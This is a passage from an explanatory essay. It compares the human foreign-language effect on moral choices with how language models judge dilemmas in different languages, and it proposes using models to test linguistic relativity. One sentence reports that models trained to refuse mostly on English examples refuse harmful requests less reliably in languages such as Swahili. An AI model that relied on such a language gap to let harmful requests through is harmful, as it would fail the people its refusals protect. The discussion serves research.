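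| Emotional force | Often weaker than that of a childhood language | None from experience, only associations in text |
| Moral rules | Learned mostly in the first language | Post-training mostly in English |

Weaker command of one language is the clearest similarity, but also the least informative, because it could cause errors without changing a model's moral outlook. The order of learning is a closer match for a model such as AceGPT, which learned most of its Arabic after its English. But although AceGPT may have learned from text that reprimands are upsetting, it has no childhood memories of being scolded in English to make English reprimands more upsetting than Arabic ones.

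*Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (2024) notes that knowing a second language better, or being more familiar with its culture, may weaken the effect in people. A model learns both the language and the culture from the same text, so the two would be hard to separate.

The closest match may be the theory that people find moral rules harder to recall in a foreign language. A model that learned to refuse harmful requests mostly from English examples may refuse them less reliably in Swahili, which would fit the drop in refusals that Aziz and colleagues found. But a drop in refusals doesn't show that the model gives more weight to outcomes.

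#### Outcomes or rules

None of the dilemma studies described earlier shows that models give more weight to outcomes in their weaker languages. Farid and colleagues found that one model emphasized duty in its Hindi explanations, which is the opposite of what the human effect would suggest, though the evidence for this emphasis is weak. Li and colleagues found leniency in Chinese, but this finding doesn't involve a choice between saving lives and obeying a rule, and Chinese is not a low-resource language. In Jin and colleagues' self-driving car dilemmas, someone dies either way, so the dilemmas don't test whether a model would break a rule against killing to save more lives.

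The footbridge and switch dilemmas would be a better test. Suppose a model pushes the man 10 per cent of the time in English and pulls the switch 80 per cent of the time. If it misreads 30 per cent of the stories in Amharic and answers those at random, it will push 22 per cent of the time (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 50) and pull 71 per cent of the time. The increase in pushing resembles the human effect but the decrease in pulling does not, so researchers would need both dilemmas to tell a change in moral outlook from confusion.

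### Models as a new test of relativity

The best reason to study relativity in models is that researchers can control everything a model reads, whereas they could not raise children in an altered language. They could take a large body of Spanish text and reverse the grammatical gender of half the nouns for objects, changing the articles and adjectives to match. They would train several models on each version and compare how the models describe keys and bridges. Both versions would contain the same stories, opinions and facts, so a consistent difference would come from grammatical gender.

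Such an experiment could show that text alone can produce an effect. Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, propose a similar use for models in research on how people learn grammar. A model can stand in for a theory in which learners start with few assumptions about language, and researchers can check whether the model learns a given pattern from a given text. They call the help from current models "quite limited", partly because the models differ in important ways from the theories they would stand in for.

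Differences between models and people also limit what such a test can show about human thought. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, note that text contains words and the relations among them but not what people see or feel. They compare a text-only model to a person born blind, who can learn much from language about how animals look but whose knowledge differs most from sighted people's on colour. They also cite estimates that a person takes in 30 million to 400 million words by age 20, three to five orders of magnitude fewer than a large language model. A grammatical habit that affects a model after trillions of words might therefore have no effect on a child.

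A model might also reproduce the result of a famous experiment because its training text describes it. Many web pages, for example, repeat the claim that German and Spanish speakers describe keys and bridges differently. To rule out this explanation, researchers would have to use new nouns or remove such pages from the training text.

Text-only models also have no equivalent of the tasks people can do without words. Xie and Alanwar note that some people with severe language loss can still do algebra and work out what others believe, so human thought is at least partly separable from language. A model that also learns from images would allow a fairer test. Researchers could train two copies on the same pictures, one with Russian captions that distinguish *goluboy* from *siniy* and one with captions that use a single word for both. They could then measure how well each copy separates the two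 blues without text.
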